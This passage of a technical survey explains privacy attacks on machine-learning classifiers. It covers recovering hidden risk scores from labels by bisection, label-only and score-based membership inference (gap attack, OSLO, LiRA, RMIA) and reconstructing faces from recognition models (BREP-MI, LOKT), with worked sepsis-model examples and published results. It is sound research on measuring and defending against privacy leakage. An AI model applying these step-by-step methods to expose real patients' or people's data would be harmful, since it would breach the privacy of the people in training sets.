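Engineers who reconstruct signals from yes-or-no measurements have the same problem. Knudson, Saab and Ward (2014), in *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation*, note that the signs of linear measurements carry no information about the length of the unknown vector. They therefore compare each measurement with a known nonzero threshold τ. If the measurement directions are random and normally distributed, and a share s of the measurements falls below τ, the length is τ / Φ⁻¹(s).

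One threshold is enough there because the measurements contain no unknown constant. The sepsis model has a constant the attacker doesn't know (−7.191), so the attacker needs a second cut-off. With only the cut-off at 0.7, a model that doubled the distance of every patient's logit from 0.847, the logit of 0.7, would give identical labels.

Suppose the screen has three categories, with boundaries at probabilities of 0.50 and 0.75, or logits of 0 and log 3 (1.099). Bisecting on lactate, with the patient's other readings unchanged, puts the first boundary at a lactate of 0.957 and the second at 2.177. The logit rises by 1.099 over 1.221 units of lactate, which is 0.9 per unit. The patient's actual lactate is 2.143 above the first boundary, so her logit is 2.143 × 0.9 = 1.929 and her probability is 0.8731. This recovers the hidden score to within about a millionth in at most forty queries. Repeating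 the process with the other inputs gives the remaining parameters.

This works only if the attacker knows the cut-offs. If the categories are "low", "medium" and "high" and their limits are unpublished, the attacker can't determine the scale. A probability rounded to one decimal place has known cut-offs at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, so the attacker can recover the scale. The additional boundaries also let the attacker check whether the logit rises linearly.

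### Inputs the attacker cannot move freely

Neither method works for someone who only reads a patient's display. If they can also see the readings, they can still use labels from many patients to narrow down the boundary, but only as slowly as if they had chosen their questions without using earlier answers.

A query limit must be very low to stop bisection. With one query, an attacker learns only a single bin, but with five, the attacker can narrow the patient's lactate boundary to a range of a tenth of a unit.

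Some fields accept only certain values. If the form takes lactate to one decimal, bisection can only narrow the boundary to between 1.8 and 1.9. The attacker can then leave lactate at 1.8 and raise the age, which has a much smaller effect per step. The result is "high risk" at 74 but not at 73. Since a year of age has the same effect as a thirtieth of a unit of lactate, the boundary at her real age must be between 1.867 and 1.9.

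Categorical inputs are a more serious obstacle because there is no halfway point between two blood types. If at least one input is continuous, the attacker can bisect on that one. For records made up entirely of yes-or-no entries, such as lists of purchases, Choquette-Choo and colleagues flip each entry with a small probability and count how often the label stays the same. This measures how robust the label is, but the inverse normal formula no longer gives a distance, because flips don't push the logit equally in both directions. For example, if all of a shopper's purchases raised the logit, removing some can only lower it.

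### Randomised answers

The noise method began as a way to attack models whose scores were withheld. Around 2019, withholding scores seemed a simple defence against membership inference because the standard attacks relied on them. That year, *Differential Privacy Defenses and Sampling Attacks for Membership Inference*, a workshop paper by Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz, presented a "sampling attack" that queried 100 noisy copies of a record and used the share that received each label in place of the missing probabilities. If the largest share was above a threshold, the attack classified the record as a member. These shares differ from the model's probabilities, but for a linear model with two classes, the largest share and the highest probability both rise with distance from the boundary, so a threshold can work on either.

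The fuller version, *Sampling Attacks* (Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020), reports an AUC of 0.89 with labels alone on a dataset of places people had visited, the same as with scores. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the AUC was 0.66 with labels and 0.78 with scores.

Their countermeasure was randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive questions. The service returns the model's label 75% of the time and a random other label the rest of the time. This reduced the two AUCs to 0.80 and 0.61. It also makes the service much less accurate for honest users. By their formula, a ten-class model's accuracy would fall from 69% to about 53%.

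The protection weakens with repeated queries. Differential privacy measures it by ε, where a change in the underlying data can multiply the probability of any answer by at most e^ε. With ten classes, that limit is 27 for one answer but 27¹⁰⁰ for 100 answers, which is too large to matter in practice. The random labels mainly add sampling error, which an attacker can reduce by sending more queries. For a record that would keep its label in 94% of noisy copies, the attacker needs about seven times as many queries to restore the original precision.

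Bisection is more fragile, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half for good. If one label in twenty is wrong, a search of twenty queries gets all correct answers only 36% of the time. In *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021), this much noise raised the median distance that HopSkipJump returned on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 0.006 to 0.022. Repeating each query three times and taking the majority answer brought it back to 0.007, but with one label in ten wrong, the majority vote gave 0.013.

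The paper's own method keeps a probability distribution over the boundary's position, the steepness of the change and the noise level. It makes the query expected to reveal the most about these three values, then updates the distribution. The median distance stayed at 0.006 at both noise levels. Very noisy models could require a million queries, but several published defences based on randomness gave almost no additional protection.

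Some systems help the attacker by drawing the label at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of returning the most probable label. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observe that repeated queries then recover those probabilities as precisely as the attacker likes. The attacker doesn't need bisection, and no scale is left unknown. For the sepsis patient, 10,000 repetitions would estimate her score of 0.8731 with a standard error of 0.003.

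An owner can block simple repetition by giving each input one random answer and reusing it for repeat queries, but the attacker can still query inputs that differ very slightly.

### When distance is a poor guide to the score

The formulas assume a flat boundary and a logit that changes at the same rate everywhere, but neither assumption has to hold for a deep network. Close to the boundary, a record's distance from it is roughly the record's logit margin divided by the local slope. The slope varies from record to record, so two records with the same score can be at quite different distances.

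Ford and colleagues compared the noise level at which 1% of copies were mislabelled with the distance to the nearest error they could find. Most test images were close to the prediction for a linear boundary. The largest deviations came from a network trained to resist adversarial examples, whose boundaries were farther away than the formula implies. These results support converting noise counts into distances, but they don't establish that distances track scores.

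*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a guarantee that also covers curved boundaries, but for a slightly different model, a classifier that returns the network's most common label among noisy copies of the input. With two classes, this classifier's boundary is at least σ Φ⁻¹(p) from the input, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability of the most common label. A flat boundary is the worst case for this classifier, but the original network's boundary can be closer.

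The two methods can disagree widely in practice. On a heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 network, Li and Zhang measured average distances of 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members with HopSkipJump, but 0.18 and 0.09 with the noise-based method. Part of the gap is by design, since the noise-based figures are lower bounds, but in a linear model the underlying distances would be identical.

A search can also lead to a class that isn't the nearest one. For one photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues found an image that the network labelled "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.189, and another that it labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, tested how often this matters. On 200 CIFAR-10 images, HopSkipJump with a single starting image failed to get within 10% of the shortest known distance in 93 cases. Starting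 from every class, and dropping the searches whose distances shrank slowly, reduced the failures to one.

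## Telling who was in the training data from labels, rounded scores and full scores

Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the records it uses, so a record's distance from the boundary helps an attacker tell whether it was in the training data. Even a single predicted label is evidence, without any measure of distance, because a model makes fewer mistakes on its training records than on new ones.

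### One label

The simplest label attack needs one query and no shadow models. The attacker, who must know the record's true label, submits the record and guesses "member" if the model labels it correctly and "non-member" if it doesn't. The rule goes back to Yeom and colleagues, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues call it the gap attack.

The name comes from a short calculation. The attack flags exactly those members that the model labels correctly, so its true positive rate is the model's accuracy on its training data. Its false positive rate is the model's accuracy on new records. Therefore

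advantage = training accuracy − test accuracy.

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack guesses right with probability 1/2 plus half the gap between training and test accuracy. The Google-hosted shopping model has a training accuracy of 99.9% and a test accuracy of 65.9%, so the attack has an advantage of 0.34 and guesses right 67% of the time.

That average is respectable for one query, but it comes almost entirely from spotting non-members. The model mislabelled 34.1% of new records and 0.1% of training records, so a wrong label is about 340 times as likely for a non-member, while a correct label is only 1.5 times as likely for a member. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack therefore finds only 0.15% of members.

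### Many labels

In 2021, two groups showed that an attacker who sees only labels can recover much of the information missing from a single label by making more queries. Both attacks flag a record as training data if the model's predicted label stays the same when the attacker alters the record. For images, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used HopSkipJump to estimate each record's distance to the decision boundary. For other data, they counted how many of 10,000 noisy copies kept the correct label. They assigned a distance of zero to records the model mislabelled, and used a shadow model to choose the distance threshold for flagging a record.

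The table shows how often each attack was correct when half of the candidates were members. The score attack had access to every probability and applied one rule to all records.

| Data | One label | Many labels | Full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 83.5% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| MNIST digits | 53.2% | 57.8% | 55.7% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| Locations visited | 72.1% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
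| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| Census incomes | 58.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% |

On three datasets, attacks using only labels did about as well as attacks using scores, or slightly better. On the hospital data, they achieved about two thirds of the improvement that scores give over a single label. On the census data, 10,000 queries gave no improvement over a single label.

The networks were trained on small datasets (1,600 records for the locations, 1,000 for the digits) and were heavily overfitted, which made any attack easier. Choquette-Choo and colleagues chose these conditions on purpose, to test whether labels alone are enough where scores were already known to reveal who was in the training data.

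They also tried an attack on images that needs far fewer queries. It queries a few rotated or shifted copies of an image, as few as three, and a classifier trained on a shadow model uses the pattern of right and wrong labels to guess whether the image was in the training data. On CIFAR-10 this beat the gap attack by three to four points. The attack was stronger still when the target had also trained on shifted copies, because the network had learned to recognise those copies. Training with shifts of up to five pixels raised the accuracy of a network trained on 2,500 images from 49.7% to 58.7% on new images. It also weakened the boundary and score attacks, as one would expect from a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

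Combining shifts with boundary distances, at about 12,500 queries per image, gave 89.2% on CIFAR-100, better than the score attack. Labels can't contain more information than scores, but the score attack used only one answer per image. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did not test a version that also used the scores of the shifted copies.

Li and Zhang's boundary attack, which uses only labels, reached an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100 with 131 queries per image, on the most overfitted networks they trained. It needs no data resembling the training set. To choose a threshold, the attacker generates images of random pixels, which are certainly non-members, and measures their distance from the model's decision boundary.

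Their other method, the transfer attack, never queries the target about the person being tested. The attacker labels its own dataset with the target's answers, trains a copy on those labels, and flags a record as a member if the copy's loss on it is low. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, this gave an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack. The labels of other images evidently revealed enough of the target's decision boundary for the copy to distinguish members it had never trained on. Limiting repeated queries about one patient would do nothing against this attack, though limiting the total number of queries might.

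Li and Zhang found that their boundary attack sometimes matched or beat an attack that used the model's scores. The score attack relied on a single shadow model, so it was a fairly weak baseline.

### One label at a chosen input

These older label attacks do badly when an attacker must keep false alarms rare. In *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) retested five of them on a CIFAR-10 network and measured the highest precision each could reach while still finding at least 1% of the members. HopSkipJump reached 64.5% with about 6,000 queries per image, noisy copies reached 61.3% with about 700, and shifted or rotated copies reached 69.2% with about ten. The best of the five, which used another boundary search, reached 71.4%.

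Like the loss-threshold attack on scores, these attacks hold every record to the same threshold, so they mistake easy images for members.

OSLO, short for "one-shot label-only", sets a separate standard for each record and then asks a single question:

1. The attacker trains several networks on similar data that doesn't include the target's training set. It uses some of them to find alterations and keeps the others as validation models.
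2. It alters the image in small steps that push the first group away from the correct class. After each step, it checks the probability that a validation model still gives to that class, and stops once this falls below a chosen level.
3. It sends the altered image to the target and flags the record as a member if the label is still correct.

The validation models show how much a record must be altered to fool a model that has not trained on it. If the target model is not fooled by that much alteration, this suggests that the record was in its training data. A lower stopping level means more alteration and fewer false alarms.

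On CIFAR-100, OSLO found 18.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, while the older attacks found at most 2.7%. At a rate of 0.1%, it found 6.7%, compared with 0.3% for the older attacks. The 0.1% figures are less reliable than the 1% figures because the test had only 1,000 non-members, so they depend on a single false alarm. When Peng and colleagues removed the validation models and altered every CIFAR-10 image by the same maximum amount, the attack found 2.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1.4%, which is hardly better than guessing. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using a separate standard for each record.

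The sepsis model shows how much one label can reveal. Only one in a thousand shadow models trained without the 71-year-old gives her a logit above 2.545. The "high risk" label starts at 0.847, so on her real record it is weak evidence of membership. But an attacker who can edit the inputs can lower her lactate from 3.1 to 1.213, which reduces her logit by 1.698. If the model still outputs "high risk", the logit for her real record must be above 2.545. This happens with 0.1% of models trained without her and 13.8% of models trained with her, the same rates that the full score allows.

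The hospital chose the cut-off, but the attacker has altered the patient's record so that her score falls where the cut-off is informative. The actual model, with its logit of 1.929, would drop the label, and the attacker would not flag her. The calculation assumes that all the models give lactate the same weight. In deep networks, the effect of an alteration varies from model to model, which makes the answer less clear. A score for the unaltered record avoids this problem.

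### Rounded and truncated scores

A service can still give some indication of confidence if it rounds its probabilities or publishes only the largest. Shokri and colleagues tested both on two networks with 100 classes each. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

| What the attacker sees | Purchases | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 probabilities | 92% | 83% |
| The three largest | 92% | 83% |
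| The largest only | 89% | 82% |
| All, rounded to three decimals | 92% | 83% |
| All, rounded to one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| The label only | 66% | 73% |

Almost all of the loss occurs in the last row. On the purchase data, full scores give the attack a 26-point advantage over a bare label, and scores rounded to one decimal keep 23 of those points.

The label-only attack's precision and recall on the purchase data imply that it flagged 99% of members and 66% of non-members. The network was right on 66% of new records, so the attack was in effect the gap attack. Shokri and colleagues suggest that the attack could also exploit which wrong class the network chose, but these figures indicate that doing so added little or nothing.

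Mild rounding has little effect on the attack because an overfitted network assigns probabilities near 1 to its training records and much lower ones to many others. Probabilities of at least 0.95 round to 1.0, and a threshold at that point separates members from non-members quite well. With full scores, the attack flagged almost every member and 15% of non-members. Rounding to one decimal raised the share of non-members flagged to about 20%.

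An attack with that many false alarms has no use for fine distinctions among the highest scores. A more careful attacker does, and so does anyone attacking a record that every model gets right. In the textbook case of sepsis, the average logits of 4 without the patient and 5 with her correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.993. The best possible attack then has the following success:

| Probability shown | Advantage | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
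|---|---|---|
| In full | 0.68 | 13.8% |
| To three decimals | 0.68 | 12.5% |
| To two decimals | 0.59 | 5.8% |
| To one decimal | 0.02 | 0.1% |

For this patient, rounding scores to one decimal removes nearly all of the attacker's advantage, while rounding to three removes almost none. Rounding to two decimals leaves a sizeable advantage, but at the low error rate the attacker finds fewer than half as many members as with full scores.

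Later tests at two decimals seem to contradict each other. *Use the Spear as a Shield* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) found that rounding to three decimals did not weaken an attack, while rounding to two cut its accuracy from 76.0% to 60.0% on purchase data and from 63.7% to 58.3% on CIFAR-100. *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy* (Long, Bindschaedler and Gunter, 2017) put every probability into a bin 0.01 wide, and its best attack on a network trained on purchase data was still right 85.3% of the time. The paper did not report the attack's accuracy without bins.

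The gap attack, which uses only labels, helps to explain the difference. The purchase network of Xue and colleagues was right on 99.3% of its training records and 79.7% of new ones, so on equal numbers of members and non-members the gap attack would be right about 60% of the time. Rounding reduced their own attack to the same level. On CIFAR-100, where the accuracies were 96.1% and 50.2%, the gap attack would be right about 73% of the time, which is better than their attack did with full scores. Their figures therefore reflect the weakness of their attack more than the amount of information that survived the rounding.

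Long and colleagues tried three attacks on the same binned outputs, where the gap attack would have scored about 68%. The first, a reproduction of the attack by Shokri and colleagues, scored 66.8%. The second compared how often shadow models trained with and without the record gave an answer in the same bin as the target's, and it scored 62.6%. This is in principle the right way to use bins, but with five models of each kind and 100 bins, most counts are zero or one. The third attack succeeded by averaging the outputs of each group of five models and checking which average was closer to the target's answer. This takes into account that neighbouring bins represent similar outputs, which a plain count ignores.

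Probabilities rounded to hundredths can therefore still contain plenty of evidence of who was in an overfitted network's training data, if the attack suits the record. Even the best attack missed some of this evidence, doing no better than guessing on one purchase record for which the reproduced older attack was right 94% of the time.

### Full scores

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, uses the logit of the model's confidence in the true answer, so it can distinguish a confidence of 0.999 from one of 0.9999. Ideally the attacker would calculate the likelihood ratio for the whole model, but nobody knows how probable a particular set of parameters is. LiRA instead calculates the ratio for this single number, using two bell curves that each need only a mean and a variance.

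The method has an online and an offline version. In the online version, the attacker trains some shadow models on the candidate record, so each new candidate requires new training runs. In the offline version, the attacker trains only models that never saw the record and checks how unusual the target model's logit would be among theirs. For the 71-year-old, 3.2% of models trained without her would give a logit of 1.929 or more, so an attacker would flag her if they tolerated 5% false positives but not if they tolerated only 0.1%. With fewer than about 64 shadow models, estimating a separate variance for each record is too unreliable, and attackers do better with one variance for all records.

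*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* reports Carlini and colleagues' results on other data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 33.2% of members in the Texas hospital data and 4.1% in the purchase data. At 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 non-members, it found 11.2% on CIFAR-100, 2.2% on CIFAR-10 and 0.85% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 network was badly overfitted, with 100% accuracy in training and 60% on new images, while the CIFAR-10 network had a gap of ten points between the two.

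RMIA, the "robust membership inference attack", is a later method that needs far fewer shadow models:

1. It divides the target's probability for the record's true answer by the average that the shadow models give. A ratio above 1 means that the target is surer than a typical model.
2. It calculates the same ratio for many other records from the population.
3. It counts the share of those records that the candidate's ratio beats, by a chosen factor if the attacker wants a stricter test, and flags the candidate if the share is high enough.

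Suppose the shadow models give the sepsis patient an average of 0.81. Her ratio is 0.8731 / 0.81, or about 1.08. If her ratio is higher than those of 970 out of 1,000 other patients, her membership score is 0.97. Comparing her ratio with theirs corrects for a target model that has higher confidence than the shadow models on every patient.

RMIA suits an attacker who can train only a few extra models, since it works with one to four, but the attacker has to query the target about all those other records. According to the *Critical Review*, it found 2.13% of members on CIFAR-10, 3.5% on CIFAR-100 and 0.06% on ImageNet with no false positives. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, conclude from earlier comparisons that RMIA and similar methods do not outperform LiRA once the attacker can train more than 128 shadow models.

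### Whether labels are as good as scores

The claim that attacks using only labels work as well as attacks using scores is based on averages, such as 88.0% against 88.1% on CIFAR-100. Both attacks in that comparison applied one rule to all records, and such rules identify few members reliably, whatever the output format. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody knew whether label-only attacks could succeed at low false positive rates.

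OSLO has since shown that label attacks can identify some members with few false positives, but Peng and colleagues compared it only with other label attacks, so comparing it with LiRA means using results from separate experiments. The closest match is on CIFAR-10, where both groups attacked a residual network trained on 25,000 images. OSLO identified 5% of members with 96.2% precision. In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, that means 50 correct identifications and two false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.2%. LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, OSLO identified 6.7% at 0.1%, while LiRA identified 11.2% at 0.001%.

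The networks and the attackers' resources differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but on this evidence attacks that use scores are clearly better than those that use labels where false alarms matter. The gap is much smaller than the older label attacks suggested. On CIFAR-100, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, giving each record its own standard raised the share of members detected from 0.3% to 6.7%, without the target revealing anything more. An attacker could also measure a record's distance from the decision boundary on the target and on many shadow models, then fit LiRA's two curves to the distances, which the label attacks of 2021 didn't do. In a linear model this should lose little compared with using the logits, but it would need some thousands of queries per record.

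### When few of the candidates are members

All of these tests used roughly as many members as non-members. If a share π of the candidates are members, the precision of an attack is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With OSLO's CIFAR-100 figures at 0.1%, precision is 98.5% when half of the candidates are members, 88% when a tenth are, and 6% when one in a thousand is. LiRA's figures at 0.001% still give 92% in the last case. A test with 1,000 non-members cannot show whether a label attack reaches such a low false positive rate.

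The *Critical Review* recalculated published results for a pool of candidates in which one in ten is a member. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset demonstrably kept a precision of at least 95%. LiRA and RMIA did so on most of their datasets, but no attack also met the review's other conditions. These require the target model to have an accuracy gap of at most ten points and accuracy within 5% of the best known, and the attack to use a reasonable amount of computation.

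The limit on computation is the most debatable condition. The review treats any attack as out of reach if it takes as much computation as training the target, which rules out LiRA with its 32 to 256 shadow models. This limit is plausible for a large network, but a laptop could train the four-parameter sepsis model 256 times in seconds.

Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA with its full 256 shadow models against better-trained targets. They trained the targets with several standard methods against overfitting and, in some tests, started from a network pretrained on other data. Both steps weakened the attack considerably, and the pretrained networks were also more accurate. These results don't quite settle how well label attacks would work on such targets, because the methods against overfitting included training on altered copies of the images. In the experiments of Choquette-Choo and colleagues,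 such training helped an attacker who queried the same kind of copies, but those networks had trained on every shifted version of a small set of images, which is an extreme case.

Researchers usually choose the attack's threshold from the target's scores for known members and non-members, which a real attacker doesn't have. When Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold on shadow models instead, the actual false positive rate differed from the intended one, and precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower. When members are rare, even a small increase in the false positive rate can sharply reduce precision. Suppose an attacker aims for a false positive rate of 0.001%, gets 0.01%, and finds 2.2% of members either way. If one candidate in a thousand is a member, precision falls from 69% to 18%.

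Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, extend existing attacks with a procedure that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged records. Previous attacks offered little assurance of this kind.

Jebreel and Sánchez found that the set of records LiRA flags at very low false positive rates changes a great deal when training is repeated with different random choices. The ranking of records by likelihood ratio is more stable, but a single run still doesn't reliably identify the few most exposed. An owner who protected only the people flagged in one test would therefore miss others at similar risk.

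*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven attacks, including the label attack with shifted copies, and found that they often expose different members at equal false positive rates. Three runs of one score attack that differed only in their random seeds also had little overlap in the members they found. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, combining several attacks and several runs of each found five times as many members as the best single attack.

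## Reconstructing training data and hidden attributes

A membership attack needs a complete record to test, but an attacker who wants to reconstruct training data may start with only a name. Suppose a face-recognition model has one class for each person. To invert it, the attacker searches for an image x that maximises log P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to person y for that image. The attacker adjusts the image while keeping the model's parameters fixed, which is the reverse of training.

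The access level determines how the attacker finds out which adjustments help. With the parameters, it can calculate the gradient, which gives the slope of the target probability for every pixel at once. With scores, it has to estimate each slope by making one pixel slightly lighter, then slightly darker, and comparing the scores. With hard labels, it learns only whether the model's label is person y (a hit) or someone else (a miss).

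### Faces from scores, and a first test of rounding

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) ran this search on models trained to recognise 40 people. On the simplest model, multiclass logistic regression, the search took 1.4 seconds with gradients. Crowd workers compared each result with five photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that none matched. They were right 75% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six answers.

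An attacker could reconstruct the same faces from scores, but it took longer. Each image had 10,304 pixels, so estimating the slopes took about 20,600 queries per step. The simplest model took fewer than six steps on average, or about 115,000 queries. Two deeper networks took thousands of steps, and at 70 milliseconds per query, a single face would have taken 50 to 80 days.

Fredrikson and colleagues then rounded the simplest model's scores. With rounding to the nearest 0.05, the search no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. They concluded that a service could publish useful scores and still resist reconstruction, but they tested only their original attack, not one adapted to rounding.

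Rounding defeats this search because the search relies on tiny changes. When the sepsis patient's lactate rises by 0.01, her score rises by about 0.001, and a score rounded to one decimal stays at 0.9. But if her lactate falls by 0.22, the rounded score drops to 0.8, and an attacker can find that point by bisection. Starting from a blank image probably hurt the search too. A model that rates 40 people as equally likely gives each a score of 0.025, which rounds to zero in steps of 0.1, so every score the attacker gets may be zero. An attacker can avoid this by starting from an image that already gets the right label.

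*Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes a defence that also hides small changes by keeping the released prediction constant in a neighbourhood around each input. An attack that takes larger steps could still find where the prediction changes.

### Searching among plausible faces

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that the plain gradient search works only on linear models and shallow networks. On deeper networks, the search tends to produce blurry images that contain little private information.

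*The Secret Revealer* got around this with a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. The attacker trains the generator on public photographs of other people, then searches for a code z that maximises log P(y | G(z)), where G(z) is the image generated from z. Every candidate is a plausible face, so the target model only has to supply enough information to choose among them.

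This made it practical to work with labels alone. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, start from the idea that the most typical members of a class lie far from its decision boundary. Label-only membership attacks look for the nearest point on the boundary, whereas this attack, BREP-MI, moves away from it:

1. The attacker generates faces until the model labels one as the target person.
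2. It picks 32 random points on a small sphere around that face's code and queries the model with the corresponding faces.
3. It averages the directions of the misses and moves the code the opposite way.
4. When all 32 points are hits, it enlarges the sphere by 30% and continues. After 1,000 rounds without success at one size, it stops and keeps the centre of the largest sphere that fitted inside the class.

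For a linear model, Kahla and colleagues prove that the estimated direction approaches the true gradient as the sphere grows. If the boundary is curved, a very large sphere makes the estimate less accurate.

Researchers usually score an inversion attack by training a second classifier on the private photographs and counting how many reconstructions it assigns to the right person. When the smallest sphere first fitted, BREP-MI succeeded for only 23% of 300 people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The search reached a sphere almost four times as wide for all 300, and BREP-MI then succeeded for 72%. The attacked model can therefore give an image the right label long before a second classifier identifies the person.

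### Attacking a substitute

An attacker can also train a substitute model on the target's labels, then run a white-box attack on the substitute, whose parameters it holds. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) describes one such attack, LOKT.

The obvious way to train a substitute is on public photographs labeled by the target. Attack accuracy was only 5.9% with this method, in part because some people in the private training data resemble almost no one in the public photographs, so the substitute gets few examples of them. LOKT trains a generator alongside the substitute to produce faces of particular people. The target labels each generated face, the substitute trains on those labels, and the substitute's feedback is used to train the generator to produce the requested person more reliably. With the same white-box attack,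 accuracy rose to 42.1%. A stronger attack on three substitutes at once reached 93.9%.

A substitute model trained only on the target's labels can provide scores to use in place of the target's own. Nguyen and colleagues explain that neural networks learn the most regular patterns first, so the faces that the substitute rates most highly tend to be ones that the target also rates highly.

The table gives attack accuracies on one network design. GMI is the attack from *The Secret Revealer*, and KED-MI is a stronger white-box attack from *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020). The score-based attack comes from *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019). Kahla and colleagues ran all the attacks except LOKT, which Nguyen and colleagues tested in the same set-up. FFHQ is a large, varied set of public face images.

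| Private faces | Generator's faces | GMI (parameters) | KED-MI (parameters) | Yang et al. (scores) | BREP-MI (labels) | LOKT (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 32.0% | 82.0% | 1.7% | 75.7% | 93.9% |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 24.0% | 62.0% | 2.0% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 19.0% | 48.0% | 0.5% | 35.7% | 58.6% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 9.0% | 48.3% | 0.7% | 46.0% | 62.1% |

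By the simulation argument, labels cannot be more useful to an attacker than scores or parameters. The score-based attack, from Yang and colleagues, was poorly suited to the task. It trains a second network to turn the target model's list of scores back into an image. Kahla and colleagues gave that network an artificial list, with 100% for the target person and zero for everyone else, and it had no generator of realistic faces to draw on. Its results are therefore almost no evidence about the value of scores.

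White-box attacks have improved as well. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one CelebA network, KED-MI scored 73.1% and the newer PLG-MI scored 98.7% by the usual evaluation method.

### The price in queries

Kahla and colleagues report that BREP-MI needs 10,000 to 16,000 queries to recover a representative face. Nguyen and colleagues counted about 18 million queries for a CelebA experiment on 300 people, or 60,000 per person. The stopping rule probably explains most of the difference, because the search ends only after 1,000 unsuccessful rounds of 32 queries, which adds 32,000 queries per person after it has found its best face.

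LOKT used 12.7 million queries, which would cost about $1,270 and take five days at the price and speed quoted earlier for membership attacks. Once the attacker has trained the substitutes, attacking another person in the model takes no further queries.

Label-only attacks are also harder on models that cover many people. *From Head to Tail* (2025) points out that these attacks need at least one starting image that the model assigns to the target. For a model with many identities, 40,000 generated faces included no such image for more than half of the people. The paper's own label-only attack targets only the people to whom the model most often assigns the first generated faces, so exposure depends partly on how closely someone resembles the public faces.

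*Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) estimates a model's scores from its labels. The attack uses noisy copies of photographs of the target person to measure distances to the decision boundary, then converts the distances into probabilities. Labels don't provide the scale for this conversion, so the attacker takes it from a small model of their own, which limits how accurate the probabilities can be. The attacker also needs other photographs of the same person, such as profile shots, so the reconstruction discloses less.

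More recent attacks mostly change the search or the generator. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes one that uses predicted labels to train a diffusion model, the kind of generator used in many image tools, to produce images of a requested person.

### What a recognisable face proves

Much of the detail in these faces comes from the public photographs used to train the generator, so skin, hair and lighting can look convincing even if none of it came from the private data. When Kahla and colleagues trained the generator on FFHQ instead of CelebA, BREP-MI's accuracy on CelebA fell from 75.7% to 46.0%. On PubFig83, switching to FFHQ raised accuracy from 66% to 80%, because the public part of PubFig83 contains only 33 people. The target models did not change in either case.

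The usual measure also overstates how often attacks succeed. Ho and colleagues re-scored 27 sets of attack results, using Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, to check whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. On pairs of real photographs, Gemini classified 94% of matching pairs and 4% of non-matching pairs as the same person.

When Gemini judged the matches, PLG-MI's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 73.7%, and from 88.7% to 48.5% with a generator trained on FFHQ. No attack reached 80%. With a generator trained on MetFaces, a set of faces from works of art, another attack's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 1.6%. That is below Gemini's false-match rate, so it is not evidence of any likeness.

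The second classifier misjudges reconstructions because it resembles the target too closely. The search accepts any image to which the target assigns a high probability, including images that score highly only because of the target's quirks, and a classifier trained on the same photographs for the same task shares many of those quirks. In one test by Ho and colleagues, the second classifier accepted 89% of reconstructions that did not show the right person, but only 0.9% of ordinary photographs paired with random names.

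The accuracies for BREP-MI and LOKT come from this kind of classifier, so they are probably too high as well. When Nguyen and colleagues asked people which of two images was closer to the real person, they chose LOKT's over BREP-MI's 64% of the time, but this comparison doesn't establish that either was a good likeness.

A reconstructed image can closely resemble a person without being a training photograph. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) describes the goal of a label-only attack as a representative input for the class, not the exact record. Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* that any good classifier allows this kind of reconstruction, because it has to connect the class with its typical features. Reducing overfitting would therefore not remove the risk.

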